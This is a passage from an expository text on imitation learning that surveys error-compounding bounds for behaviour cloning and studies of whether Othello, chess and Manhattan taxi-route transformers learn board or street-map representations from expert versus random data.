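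DAgger's bound grows linearly with the length of the task, T, because it measures errors in the states that the clone reaches. Let ε now be the rate at which the clone disagrees with the expert in those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the clone acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task, moving the handover one step later adds to the cost only when the clone errs at that step, and then by at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end therefore adds at most uTε on average. There is no second factor of T because ε already includes the errors that follow from earlier errors.

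If u = 1, the bound for an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps is 1. If the expert may need five steps to repair a mistake, the bound is 5. If the expert cannot repair some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. On the five-junction road, turning off ends the trip, so asking the expert what to do on the side road would not help. Chang, Uehara and colleagues also point out in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* that methods like DAgger cannot provably avoid covariate shift when the expert cannot recover.

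The two bounds also use different error rates, so one cannot put the same ε into both. A DAgger clone has to match the expert in a wider range of states, and a simple model may do so less accurately than it would on the demonstrations alone. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the clones does nearly as well in the states it visits as the best single policy does on all the states collected. The proof requires a strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The kart model's loss was strongly convex, but the losses of deep networks generally aren't.

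DAgger is also demanding for the expert. The planning program that served as the expert in Mario could choose actions for any number of states, but a human driver has to say how they would steer a car that does not respond to them. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) considers this impractical in many settings.

### When longer tasks do not make imitation harder

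The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead start from the number of demonstrations and ask how often a clone trained on them will depart from the expert at all.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks one that matches the expert at every step of 1,000 demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert in at least 1% of runs has at most a 0.99^1000 chance, or about 0.00004, of matching all the demonstrations. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates is this bad and still matches is therefore at most about 4%. So the chosen policy very probably completes more than 99% of runs without error, and the calculation is the same whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

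The chance that the expert and the clone ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Foster and colleagues use this symmetry to avoid the extra factor of T that usually appears when a proof moves from the expert's states to the clone's.

Their theorem applies to behaviour cloning with log loss, the loss defined earlier in terms of log π_θ(a | s). With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

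8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The length of the task does not appear. The result depends on four assumptions:

- **The model can represent the expert's policy exactly.** Otherwise some error may remain however much data there is.
- **The total reward has a fixed limit.** If each step can earn up to 1, R grows with T and so does the bound, but this is still better than quadratic growth.
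- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step.** If it has separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with T, and with rewards at every step the bound is quadratic again.
- **The expert is deterministic.** For an expert who acts partly at random, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of T.

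The choice of loss matters because a network rarely matches its demonstrations perfectly. With log loss, falling slightly short of the minimum weakens the guarantee only slightly, however long the task is. Minimising the number of wrong actions gives an equally good guarantee if that number reaches zero, but otherwise the guarantee can worsen as the task length T grows.

This is consistent with the calculation that gave 37 bad steps. A clone with an independent 1% chance of error at each step departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs, so it would have failed to match most of the demonstrations it was trained on. That can happen if the model is too simple or lacks an input the expert used, but not if it can represent the expert's behavior and training succeeds.

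Foster and colleagues tested the theorem with tasks of 50 to 500 steps. For a simulated two-legged walker, the clone's shortfall hardly changed with length. In the Atari game BeamRider it shrank a little, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more data. The shortfall did grow with length in a third task, where a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the policy becoming more complicated, and a rough measure of the network's complexity grew as well. They gave each clone the same architecture as its expert so that the first assumption would hold. The experiments therefore support the theorem but provide little evidence about how often the assumption holds for human demonstrators.

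They also prove that, under these conditions, asking the expert questions during training cannot improve the bound in general, though it can still help in particular cases. In one artificial example, two possible experts are hard to tell apart from their demonstrations, but a state that neither ever visits would reveal which one is acting. A learner that deliberately goes there identifies the expert within a few episodes. Learning from demonstrations alone misses this benefit because the demonstrations don't contain that state, and DAgger misses it because it isn't designed to seek that state out.

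### When small errors grow exponentially

The argument about matching runs requires the clone to choose exactly the expert's action. It can do this when it chooses among buttons or words, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. A clone that has learned from angles of 3.1 and 3.3 degrees will not produce exactly 3.2174 degrees when the expert would. It will differ slightly from the expert at almost every step, so the outcome depends on whether the environment shrinks or enlarges these differences.

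Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that they can grow exponentially. Their simplest example resembles the drifting car. The state changes by the rule

x′ = ξρx + u,

where ρ is greater than 1 and ξ is either +1 or −1. If nobody steers, the drift grows in both cases. With ξ = +1 it stays on the same side, and with ξ = −1 it switches sides at every step. The expert knows ξ and cancels any drift exactly, so after the first step the demonstrations contain only x = 0 and u = 0, whichever value is the true one.

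Near the middle of the lane, any smooth rule the clone learns is approximately u = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies the drift by k + ρ in one environment and by k − ρ in the other. These factors differ by 2ρ, so at least one has an absolute value of at least ρ. With ρ = 1.1, an initial error of one millimetre can grow to nearly 14 metres in 100 steps.

The main theorem is more striking than the growth of errors in an already unstable environment, because it concerns environments where errors die away both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. The state now consists of two numbers, p and q. In the part of the demonstrations near the origin, p is always zero and only q varies, and the expert behaves the same way in both candidate environments.

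In one of these environments, p would grow by itself, but its interaction with q holds it back. The expert's action cancels the effect of q on p and separately corrects any error in p. The clone learns to cancel the effect of q because the demonstrations contain many examples of it. It doesn't learn the correction because p was always zero in the demonstrations. The clone therefore removes the effect that held p back without having learned the correction the expert uses in its place.

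Guessing the other half doesn't help, because the two environments need opposite corrections. For one choice of the construction's parameters, the clone multiplies an error in p by 1.5 + a in one environment and by a − 0.875 in the other, where a is the clone's response to p. Whatever a is, the error grows in magnitude by at least about 19% per step in at least one of the environments. The initial error comes from another region, where half the runs begin. The expert's action there is a complicated curve, and its first action brings p exactly to zero. The clone can only approximate the curve, so it misses zero slightly.

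In this family of problems, the clone can do worse than the expert by an amount at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for any learning method, even one that also knows the rewards, as long as it produces a smooth, memoryless policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment can be unstable without control, no method using expert data alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

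They also trained clones on a simulated version of the stable construction. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in actual runs rose. Purely random actions did better than every trained policy, because the environment damped their effects.

The problem comes from not knowing the environment. A learner that knew how its actions affected the state could restrict itself to policies that keep errors small. In the one-dimensional example, a policy with memory could even take one action, see where the state drifted, work out ξ, and cancel the drift from then on. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*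 that committing to several actions at a time, or adding noise while the expert acts, can also prevent this growth under suitable conditions.

These results describe the worst case. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task. The exponential result doesn't apply directly to language models, because they choose from a finite set of tokens.

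### Three regimes

Much of the apparent disagreement between these results comes from what they assume about the model and the data. Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations:

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the clone's states? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None |
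| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | At most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε |

In the Goldilocks regime, the clone visits any state at most C times as often as the expert does. If C = 5, u = 1, the error rate is 0.01 and the task has 100 steps, the bound is 5 instead of 100. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can remove the factor C. The developer runs the clone in the simulator to find which of the expert's states it visits most, then gives those states more weight in training. This needs no new answers from the expert, but it works only if the expert's data contain those states.

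They could not demonstrate the benefit on standard benchmarks because behaviour cloning already did too well there. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 500 on the cart-pole, the same as the expert, and 5,349 on a simulated walker against the expert's 5,496. Its largest shortfall was on a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, with wide variation between runs. They conclude that these benchmarks are in the easy regime and so reveal little about compounding errors in real robots.

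Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including one by de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from behaviour cloning. With better optimisation and different models, cloning did reasonably well. This suggests that some of the failures attributed to causal confusion came partly from models and training, not just the demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues' theorem describes the easy regime with a limited number of demonstrations. The kart experiment looks like the hard regime, since a linear model probably could not reproduce a person's steering and the person rarely drove near the edge. Simchowitz and colleagues' stable construction doesn't fit neatly into any of the three regimes. The model can represent the expert, so the problem would be easy with unlimited data. But any finite set of demonstrations leaves small errors, which lead the model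 into states the expert never visits.

### Failing with or without a good map

These theorems are about cost and reward. They place no condition on what the model represents internally, so if the model fails off the expert's path, that is weak evidence about its world model.

The Mario clone's input described every cell in a 22 by 22 grid around Mario, including any blocks, so the clone had the obstacle's position. But the demonstrations included no example of which buttons to press there. Even a network that kept a perfect map of the level in its activations could have got stuck in the same place for the same reason.

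Recovering well from errors isn't good evidence that a model has a map of its environment either. Both before and after DAgger, the kart model multiplied each pixel value by a weight and added up the results. It learned to stay on the track without gaining any capacity to represent where it was.

In the example with the unknown ξ, however, the clone fails because it is missing a fact about its environment. No probe could recover the value of ξ from a clone trained only on those demonstrations, because the demonstrations are the same for both values. To distinguish this kind of failure from Mario's, a researcher would have to put the model in an off-path state and examine its activations as well as its actions. If a probe can read the position of a wall from a network that keeps walking into it, and the same probe fails on the raw input, the network encodes the wall's position but hasn't learned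 the right response.

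## Othello and chess models trained on skilled or random games

Board games make it easy to check what a model has learned about an off-path state, because a program can work out the exact position after any sequence of moves. Skilled and random games are also easy to get, since experts have left records of many thousands of games and a computer can generate as many random legal games as needed.

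In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained networks on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on colours across the board, and one move can change many of them.

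The networks were eight-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They received each game as a list of squares, with no board and no rules, and learned to predict the next move. Li and colleagues trained one on championship games from an archive of about 140,000, holding out a fifth of the archive for validation. They trained the other on 20 million games of random legal moves.

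| Measure | Untrained | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions that are illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error of a linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest error of a nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, did much better than the linear one on both trained networks but hardly better on the untrained one. So the nonlinear probe was probably decoding a board state already present in the trained networks' activations rather than computing it.

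Memorised games don't explain the random-game network's low error rate. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues retrained the network on 20 million random games that never began with one of them, which excluded a quarter of the possible games. The four openings are rotations or reflections of one another, but the network had no information about how the squares were arranged. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, presumably because the remaining games showed the same rules in so many positions.

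### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its record of the board by altering that record. They gave the network part of a game and adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, for instance from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original colour. If the network uses this record to predict moves, its predictions should then fit the altered board.

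They counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and counted as errors any legal moves it had missed and any illegal ones it had included. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that can arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the network uses the representation. But the scores appear to come from the random-game network alone, so they can't be used to compare the two kinds of data.

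In a related test, Li and colleagues compared the two networks by altering one square at a time and recording how much less likely the network's top move became. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, but in the championship network many other squares mattered as well. Predicting a random move requires only working out which moves are legal, whereas predicting a champion's move also requires accounting for strategy. The two networks were therefore learning different tasks, in addition to being trained on different positions.

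### Matching the number of games

The random-game network also had nearly 180 times as many training games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on various amounts of the same two datasets. These are the shares of illegal predictions from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when they trained it from scratch:

| Training games | Championship | Random |
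|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 113,000 (all the championship games) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| About 23.8 million (all the random games) | – | under 0.1% |

With 20,000 training games, the championship version of each of the seven types of model made fewer errors, whether or not the model had first learned from ordinary text. The gap was wider when GPT-2 had to produce two moves in a row, with an error rate of 34.7% for the championship version and 70.8% for the other. So the original difference between 5.17% and 0.01% is not evidence that models learn the rules less well from expert play.

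Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on its own kind of game, so their comparison doesn't show that expert games are better training data. Champions follow well-known openings and choose among a few sensible moves, so a model tested on their games can often predict a legal move by predicting a popular one. But random games soon reach positions that nobody has seen before.

A model may also pass a legal-move test with very little knowledge of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of Connect Four with 1,000 rows. Players may drop a disc into any of the seven columns that isn't full, so a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

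The matched comparison does not test transfer, because no model trained on championship games had to predict moves in random games, or the reverse. It also does not measure how the models represent the board, because the legal-move test does not examine activations. Yuan and Søgaard compared activations between different types of model and found them similar after a simple mapping. But two models can have similar activations without either representing the board correctly, and neither dataset produced consistently higher similarity.

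### Putting both Othello models in the same positions

Vafa and colleagues gave the two original networks the same tests. One test, *compression*, checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two different openings that lead to the same board. Another, *distinction*, checks whether it separates boards that allow different continuations. They also had each network play games in which they replaced some of its moves with random legal ones, which they call detours.

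| Test (a perfect score is 1) | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Share of games fully legal, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% of moves replaced | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 10% of moves replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 50% of moves replaced | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The championship network's perfect score without random moves is surprising. At its 5.17% error rate in championship games, only about 4% of 60-move games would have been fully legal if errors were independent. Its own choices apparently kept it in positions like those in its training data. A network that always plays its top choice may also play very few different games. With just one random move in a hundred, a third of its games included an illegal move. Similarly, the driving clones did well until a small error took them off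 the expert's path.

The consistency scores probably exaggerate the difference. A network "allows" a move in these tests only if it gives the move a probability of at least 1%. A network that imitates champions will give many terrible moves less than that, even if it has learned that they are legal, and this lowers its recall. The order of moves may also reveal something about the players, so predicting different continuations from the same board could be justified. The detour test avoids both problems because it requires only one legal move at a time.

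None of these tests controls for the number of training games, because Vafa and colleagues used the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They also drew the boards for the consistency tests from random games, and random detours lead to the kinds of position that the random-game network trained on. The detour results are still good evidence that the championship network had learned little about legal play in positions that experts rarely reach. They don't show whether it would have learned more from 20 million championship games, which is more than have ever been played.

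### Chess as a test of quantity

There are far more recorded games of chess than of Othello. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already proposed chess as a test of whether language models keep track of a world. It reports that predictions were worse when the training set was small, and that including parts of the board state in the training sequences helped considerably in that case.

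Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the small amount of training data also explained the poor results from human Othello games. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times the size of the championship Othello dataset. The networks received the text of each game one character at a time.

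The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of its squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the network's activations to erase a piece it was about to move, while leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%.

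So a network doesn't need random games to form a readable representation of the board and use it. But Karvonen's experiment differed from the Othello work in more than the quantity of data. Chess has different rules, and the players were roughly club level rather than champions, with an average rating of about 1,690, so their games contain plenty of mistakes and odd positions. Karvonen also had no network trained on random chess games for comparison.

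Karvonen also had the network play from boards set up with 20 random moves. Its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. A probe for the players' skill classified 99.4% of such games as the work of weak players, which suggests that unfamiliar positions were not the only cause of the drop. Karvonen then subtracted the network's average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the difference to the activations during play. This raised the win rate to 43.2%, though on ordinary boards the same change raised it only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

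A large part of the drop therefore seems to come from the network imitating the bad players who would normally produce such positions, much as the clone infers a taxi passenger's destination from its own earlier turns. A network that tracks the board well can still play weakly in strange positions if it wrongly infers whom to imitate.

### Equal numbers of chess games

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, come closest to a controlled chess experiment. They trained separate networks of the same type on 500,000 random games, 500,000 high-quality games, and larger sets. They had each network play 1,000 games against several opponents, including one that moved at random, and counted the games in which the network broke the rules.

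| Measure | 500,000 random | 500,000 high-quality | 10 million random | 16 million human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in its own kind of game | 96.3% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Probe accuracy, mostly on occupied squares | 60.1% | 74.7% | 88.1% | 91.8% |
| Games with a violation against a random opponent | 95.4% | 82.3% | 67.3% | 10.7% |

On these figures, training on skilled games looks at least as good as training on random ones, even for tracking the board. But the comparison is imperfect because the random games were longer, at about 97 moves against 75, and probes became less accurate late in the game. Each network also began its test games with openings from its own training set.

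Game length affects the violation rates too. After the opening, games between the 16-million-game network and the random opponent lasted about 50 moves on average, against 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games. The likely reason is that the network trained on human games soon checkmated its opponent, which left it fewer chances to make an illegal move. A violation could also be a false prediction that the game was over. When Balogh and Jelasity counted only illegal moves, the order of the two 500,000-game networks reversed, with violations in 60.9% of games for the random-game network and 72.4% for the other. (Their separate counts don't add up to the overall rates, so this reversal is weak evidence.)

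They also tried a training target that separates the positions a network is trained on from the moves it learns to prefer. The network learned to predict all the legal moves in a position instead of the move the player made. With 16 million human games, this raised the share of legal moves from 99.85% to 99.98%, and the networks' predictions agreed better with the rules. But violations against the random opponent rose from 10.7% to 91.4%. The networks no longer played to win, so games went on much longer, and many networks failed after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A network that has learned more about legal moves may therefore look worse on a test that makes it play for longer.

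Balogh and Jelasity are also more sceptical than Karvonen about probes. When they trained networks to report the board as well as predict moves, the probes became almost perfect, but the networks broke the rules about as often as before. In the final layer, the directions that mattered for the board were almost independent of those that mattered for the next move. This may not contradict Karvonen's result, because he intervened on the middle layers. A network could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move and need it little by the final layer.

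### Skilled training and unfamiliar positions

A model can have a high legal-move rate and still handle unfamiliar positions poorly. Balogh and Jelasity had the network trained on 16 million human games play from random openings of different lengths. Its opponents were the random player used before and an adversary that chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

| Opening | Violations against a random opponent | Violations against the adversary |
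|---|---|---|
| From the training games | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The network gets much worse as it moves away from human play, although it trained on over a billion human moves. Yet even after 60 random moves, it broke the rules less often than the network trained on 10 million random games did after openings from its own training data. That network's figures were 67.3% and 97.2%. The comparison is uneven because the human games contained about 17% more moves in total and the test games differed in length, but it is evidence against the view that training on random games is always better for learning the rules.

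Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, removed strategy from the problem by training four types of network to predict the board after every move in 10 million human games. A prediction counted as correct only if the network got every square right, along with whose turn it was, the move counters and the special moves still available. They tested the networks on new human games and on random games cut to the same lengths.

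The largest networks got 99.95–99.99% of positions right in human games and 96.60–99.03% in random ones. For the next size down, the ranges were 99.85–99.94% and 92.51–98.06%. The networks differed clearly on random games but barely on human games, where all the scores were nearly perfect. Random games were even harder at their original, longer lengths, where one network got only 61.19% of positions right, compared with 98.71% in the shortened games.

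These networks didn't have to predict players' moves, so the extra errors can't come from a bias toward good moves. The rules were also the same in both tests, so the likely cause is that human games contain too few of the situations that random play produces. The errors are still rare in games of ordinary length, so a few million human games seem to be enough for a network to learn most of what it needs to update a chessboard, if its training directly rewards doing so.

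Other recent work on chess-trained models is harder to interpret. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a small language model on positions paired with their best moves. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves in 98.5% of test puzzle positions, while a version trained on positions from games between chess engines did so in only 28.3%. Tang calls the distribution of positions a dominant factor. But the second version had only about 55,000 training positions, some 240 times fewer, and the test used puzzles like those the first version had trained on. The original Othello experiment has the same confound.

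Tang's results for ChessGPT, a larger model trained on chess games and writing about chess, are more informative about brittleness. ChessGPT's developers had reported that telling the model how the position stood raised its accuracy on checkmate puzzles from 26.5% to 71.4%. On Tang's puzzles, the same kind of hint raised accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which is within the margin of error. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) likewise found that general-purpose language models play decently in positions close to those they probably saw in training, but generalise poorly beyond them. The paper acknowledges that unfamiliar positions may also be tactically harder.

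*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its network has about 270 million parameters and learned to copy an engine's best move in over 500 million positions, with certain situations held out for testing. But the network received the full board as input each time, so it didn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. Success in this setting is therefore stronger evidence about applying the rules than about tracking the state.

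### Skill, diversity or quantity?

These studies isolate the effect of quantity better than any other effect. When the type of network and the kind of game stay the same, training on more games reliably helps. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, increasing the training set from 500,000 random games to 2 million and then 10 million raised the share of legal moves from 96.3% to 99.1% and then 99.9%. The Othello results show the same trend for both championship and random games. Quantity may therefore plausibly explain much of the original Othello gap, but determining how much would require a far larger championship dataset.

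The chess tests from random positions keep the trained network the same and change only the positions. Performance falls, even after training on millions of human games. This is evidence that narrow coverage leaves gaps in what the network learns, but it doesn't show whether a network trained on an equal amount of random play would do better overall.

None of the studies separates the effect of skill from that of diversity, because swapping expert games for random ones changes both. A better experiment would have strong players or engines play on from many randomly chosen positions, which would give data as skilled as championship games but much more varied. Researchers could then train three identical networks on equal numbers of moves, one on this data, one on ordinary expert games and one on random games, and test each network on positions from all three sources.

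## Street-map models trained on shortest routes or random walks

City streets also allow exact checks, because a map shows which turns are possible at every intersection. Vafa and colleagues applied the consistency tests that had separated the two Othello networks to a larger study of taxi routes in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training example consists of an origin, a destination, a list of turns such as "north, east, east", and an end marker. The networks never received the map and learned only to predict the next item in the list.

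The researchers made routes in three ways:

- **Shortest paths.** They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and computed the shortest route between them.
- **Noisy shortest paths.** They added random delays to the streets, as traffic would, and recomputed the best routes. They did this with 50 different sets of delays.
- **Random walks.** They picked a starting intersection at random and followed random streets for 3 to 100 moves. The destination was wherever the walk ended.

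The expert in the first two datasets is a route-finding program. Its data resemble those of the taxi driver on the five-junction road, who never makes a mistake but serves many destinations. For each of the about 21 million pairings of a current intersection with a destination, the shortest-path data contain at most one turn, except where routes tie. Random walks also include turns that lead away from the destination.

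On new journeys like those in its training data, each model produced a valid route at least 96% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

### Compression and distinction

In these tests, a state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Suppose "north, east" and "east, north" both take a taxi from its starting point to corner A. The compression test samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route. The pair of routes passes if the model, given the second route, assigns every turn in those continuations a probability above 1%.

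The distinction test uses two different states. Suppose that a taxi can drive north and then east from corner A, but that from corner B the street north has no turning to the east. "North" is possible from both corners, so it cannot tell them apart, but "north, east" can. Let T be the set of shortest continuations that are possible from A but not from B, and M the set of shortest continuations that the model allows after a route to A but not after a route to B. Then

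recall = (members of T that the model allows only after the route to A) / |T|,

precision = (members of M that are really possible only from A) / |M|.

If T has five members and the model separates the corners with one of them, its recall is 0.2. If M has ten members and four are correct, its precision is 0.4.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
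| Training tokens | 0.12 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top predictions that are legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Accuracy of a probe for the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

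The models score almost equally well on legal turns and the probe, but very differently on the new tests. The exact scores depend heavily on the 1% threshold. When Vafa and colleagues varied it from 10% to one in a million, the random-walk model's compression score rose from 0.16 to 0.99, though that model beat the shortest-path model at every threshold they tried.

As with the championship Othello network, a preference for good moves may partly explain the low distinction scores. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because lowering the threshold to one in 10,000 raised the shortest-path model's recall only from 0.18 to 0.29.

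### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also ran their detour test on the street-map models, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Turns replaced | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of them would have no detours. The model's routes remained valid 69% of the time. For noisy shortest paths, which average about 52 turns, the same calculation gives 59%, and 52% of the model's routes remained valid. These figures suggest that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

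The tests do favour the random-walk model. The compression and distinction tests used random walks as routes, and each model navigated journeys like those in its own training data, so the random-walk model's destinations were often nearby. But short journeys can't explain the detour results, because the random-walk model completed 97% of its routes when half of all turns were replaced. At that rate, a ten-turn journey has only about one chance in 1,000 of avoiding a detour.

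The gap was much smaller when Vafa and colleagues chose origins and destinations at random and did not interfere with the models' routes. About 75% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid, compared with 65% for noisy shortest paths and 80% for random walks.

### Quantity, size and starting points

The random-walk model had 31 times as many training routes as the shortest-path model and 17 times as many parameters. Its routes started anywhere in Manhattan with equal probability, while the other routes started where real passengers had hailed taxis. Any of these differences could have helped the random-walk model.

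The noisy shortest-path dataset had ten times as many routes as the plain one, and the model trained on it was as large as the random-walk model. Yet it was barely better at distinction than the model trained on plain shortest paths, and slightly worse at compression and under detours. This suggests that more data and a bigger network did little to improve the map while the routes remained efficient.

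A much smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained each network on a million examples. They found a map-like code in a network trained on random walks through four-by-four grids, but not in networks trained to find shortest paths. However, the networks also had different tasks.

### A faithful map inside the random-walk model

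Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from recovering the street map. When they tried to reconstruct the map from its routes, adding a street only where a route couldn't be followed without one, the result had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same models' activations and reached a different conclusion. They computed a direction in activation space for each intersection by averaging a model's activations over many visits to it and subtracting the model's average over all intersections. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations.

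| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually redirects the taxi | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Correct prediction of where a turn leads | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose full set of legal turns is readable | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |

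The second row is the best evidence that the random-walk model uses its map. The researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different turns. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the model's activations and added the second's. In 200 trials, the model then made the correct turn for the second intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used randomly chosen intersections.

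The third row gives results for probes trained to predict which intersection each possible turn would lead to, and tested at intersections left out of their training. These results show that the random-walk model contains information about how the streets connect, as well as where the taxi is.

### Why 12.7% and 91% can both be right

The shortest-path model's 12.7% is compatible with the original probe's 91% accuracy because the two figures measure different things. The 91% is an average over moments in taxi rides, so busy intersections count for more. The 12.7% is the share of intersections that pass a 90% threshold, with each intersection counted once. If a method identified every intersection correctly on 89% of visits, its average accuracy would be 89%, but no intersection would pass the threshold.

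Accuracy also depends on the method used to read the position. In a separate test on the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for their simpler method, which uses averages. A probe can learn to combine weak and tangled clues that averages miss. However, when they tested a probe on intersections left out of the probe's training, it identified the current one only 50.3% of the time in the shortest-path model and 33.2% in the noisy one, compared with over 99% in the random-walk models.

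So the shortest-path model's activations usually contain the taxi's position, but encode it inconsistently across the map. The reanalysis may still slightly underrate this model, because Beckmann and colleagues developed their method on the random-walk model, and another model could store a good map differently. The detour results make it less likely that this bias in the method is the main explanation for the inconsistency.

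### A rough check on quantity

Beckmann and colleagues used the original study's models, so their comparison has the same confounds. But they also trained a smaller network, with about as many parameters as the shortest-path model, on random walks and tested copies of it saved during training. Each update used about 65,000 tokens, so readers can compare the datasets at roughly equal sizes.

After 10,000 updates, this network had trained on about 0.66 billion tokens, less than half the size of the noisy shortest-path dataset. At that point, the simple method reliably identified 71.1% of intersections, compared with 17.1% for the noisy shortest-path model, which was 17 times larger and had gone through its whole dataset five times. The amount of training data and the size of the model therefore can't explain the gap.

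The check is less conclusive for plain shortest paths. After 0.1 billion tokens, slightly less than the size of that dataset, the small random-walk network had 8.8% of intersections above the threshold. After 0.2 billion it had 21.8%. The shortest-path model's 12.7% is between the two, so its low score could be due largely to having too little data. (The match is loose, because the shortest-path model went through its data repeatedly.)

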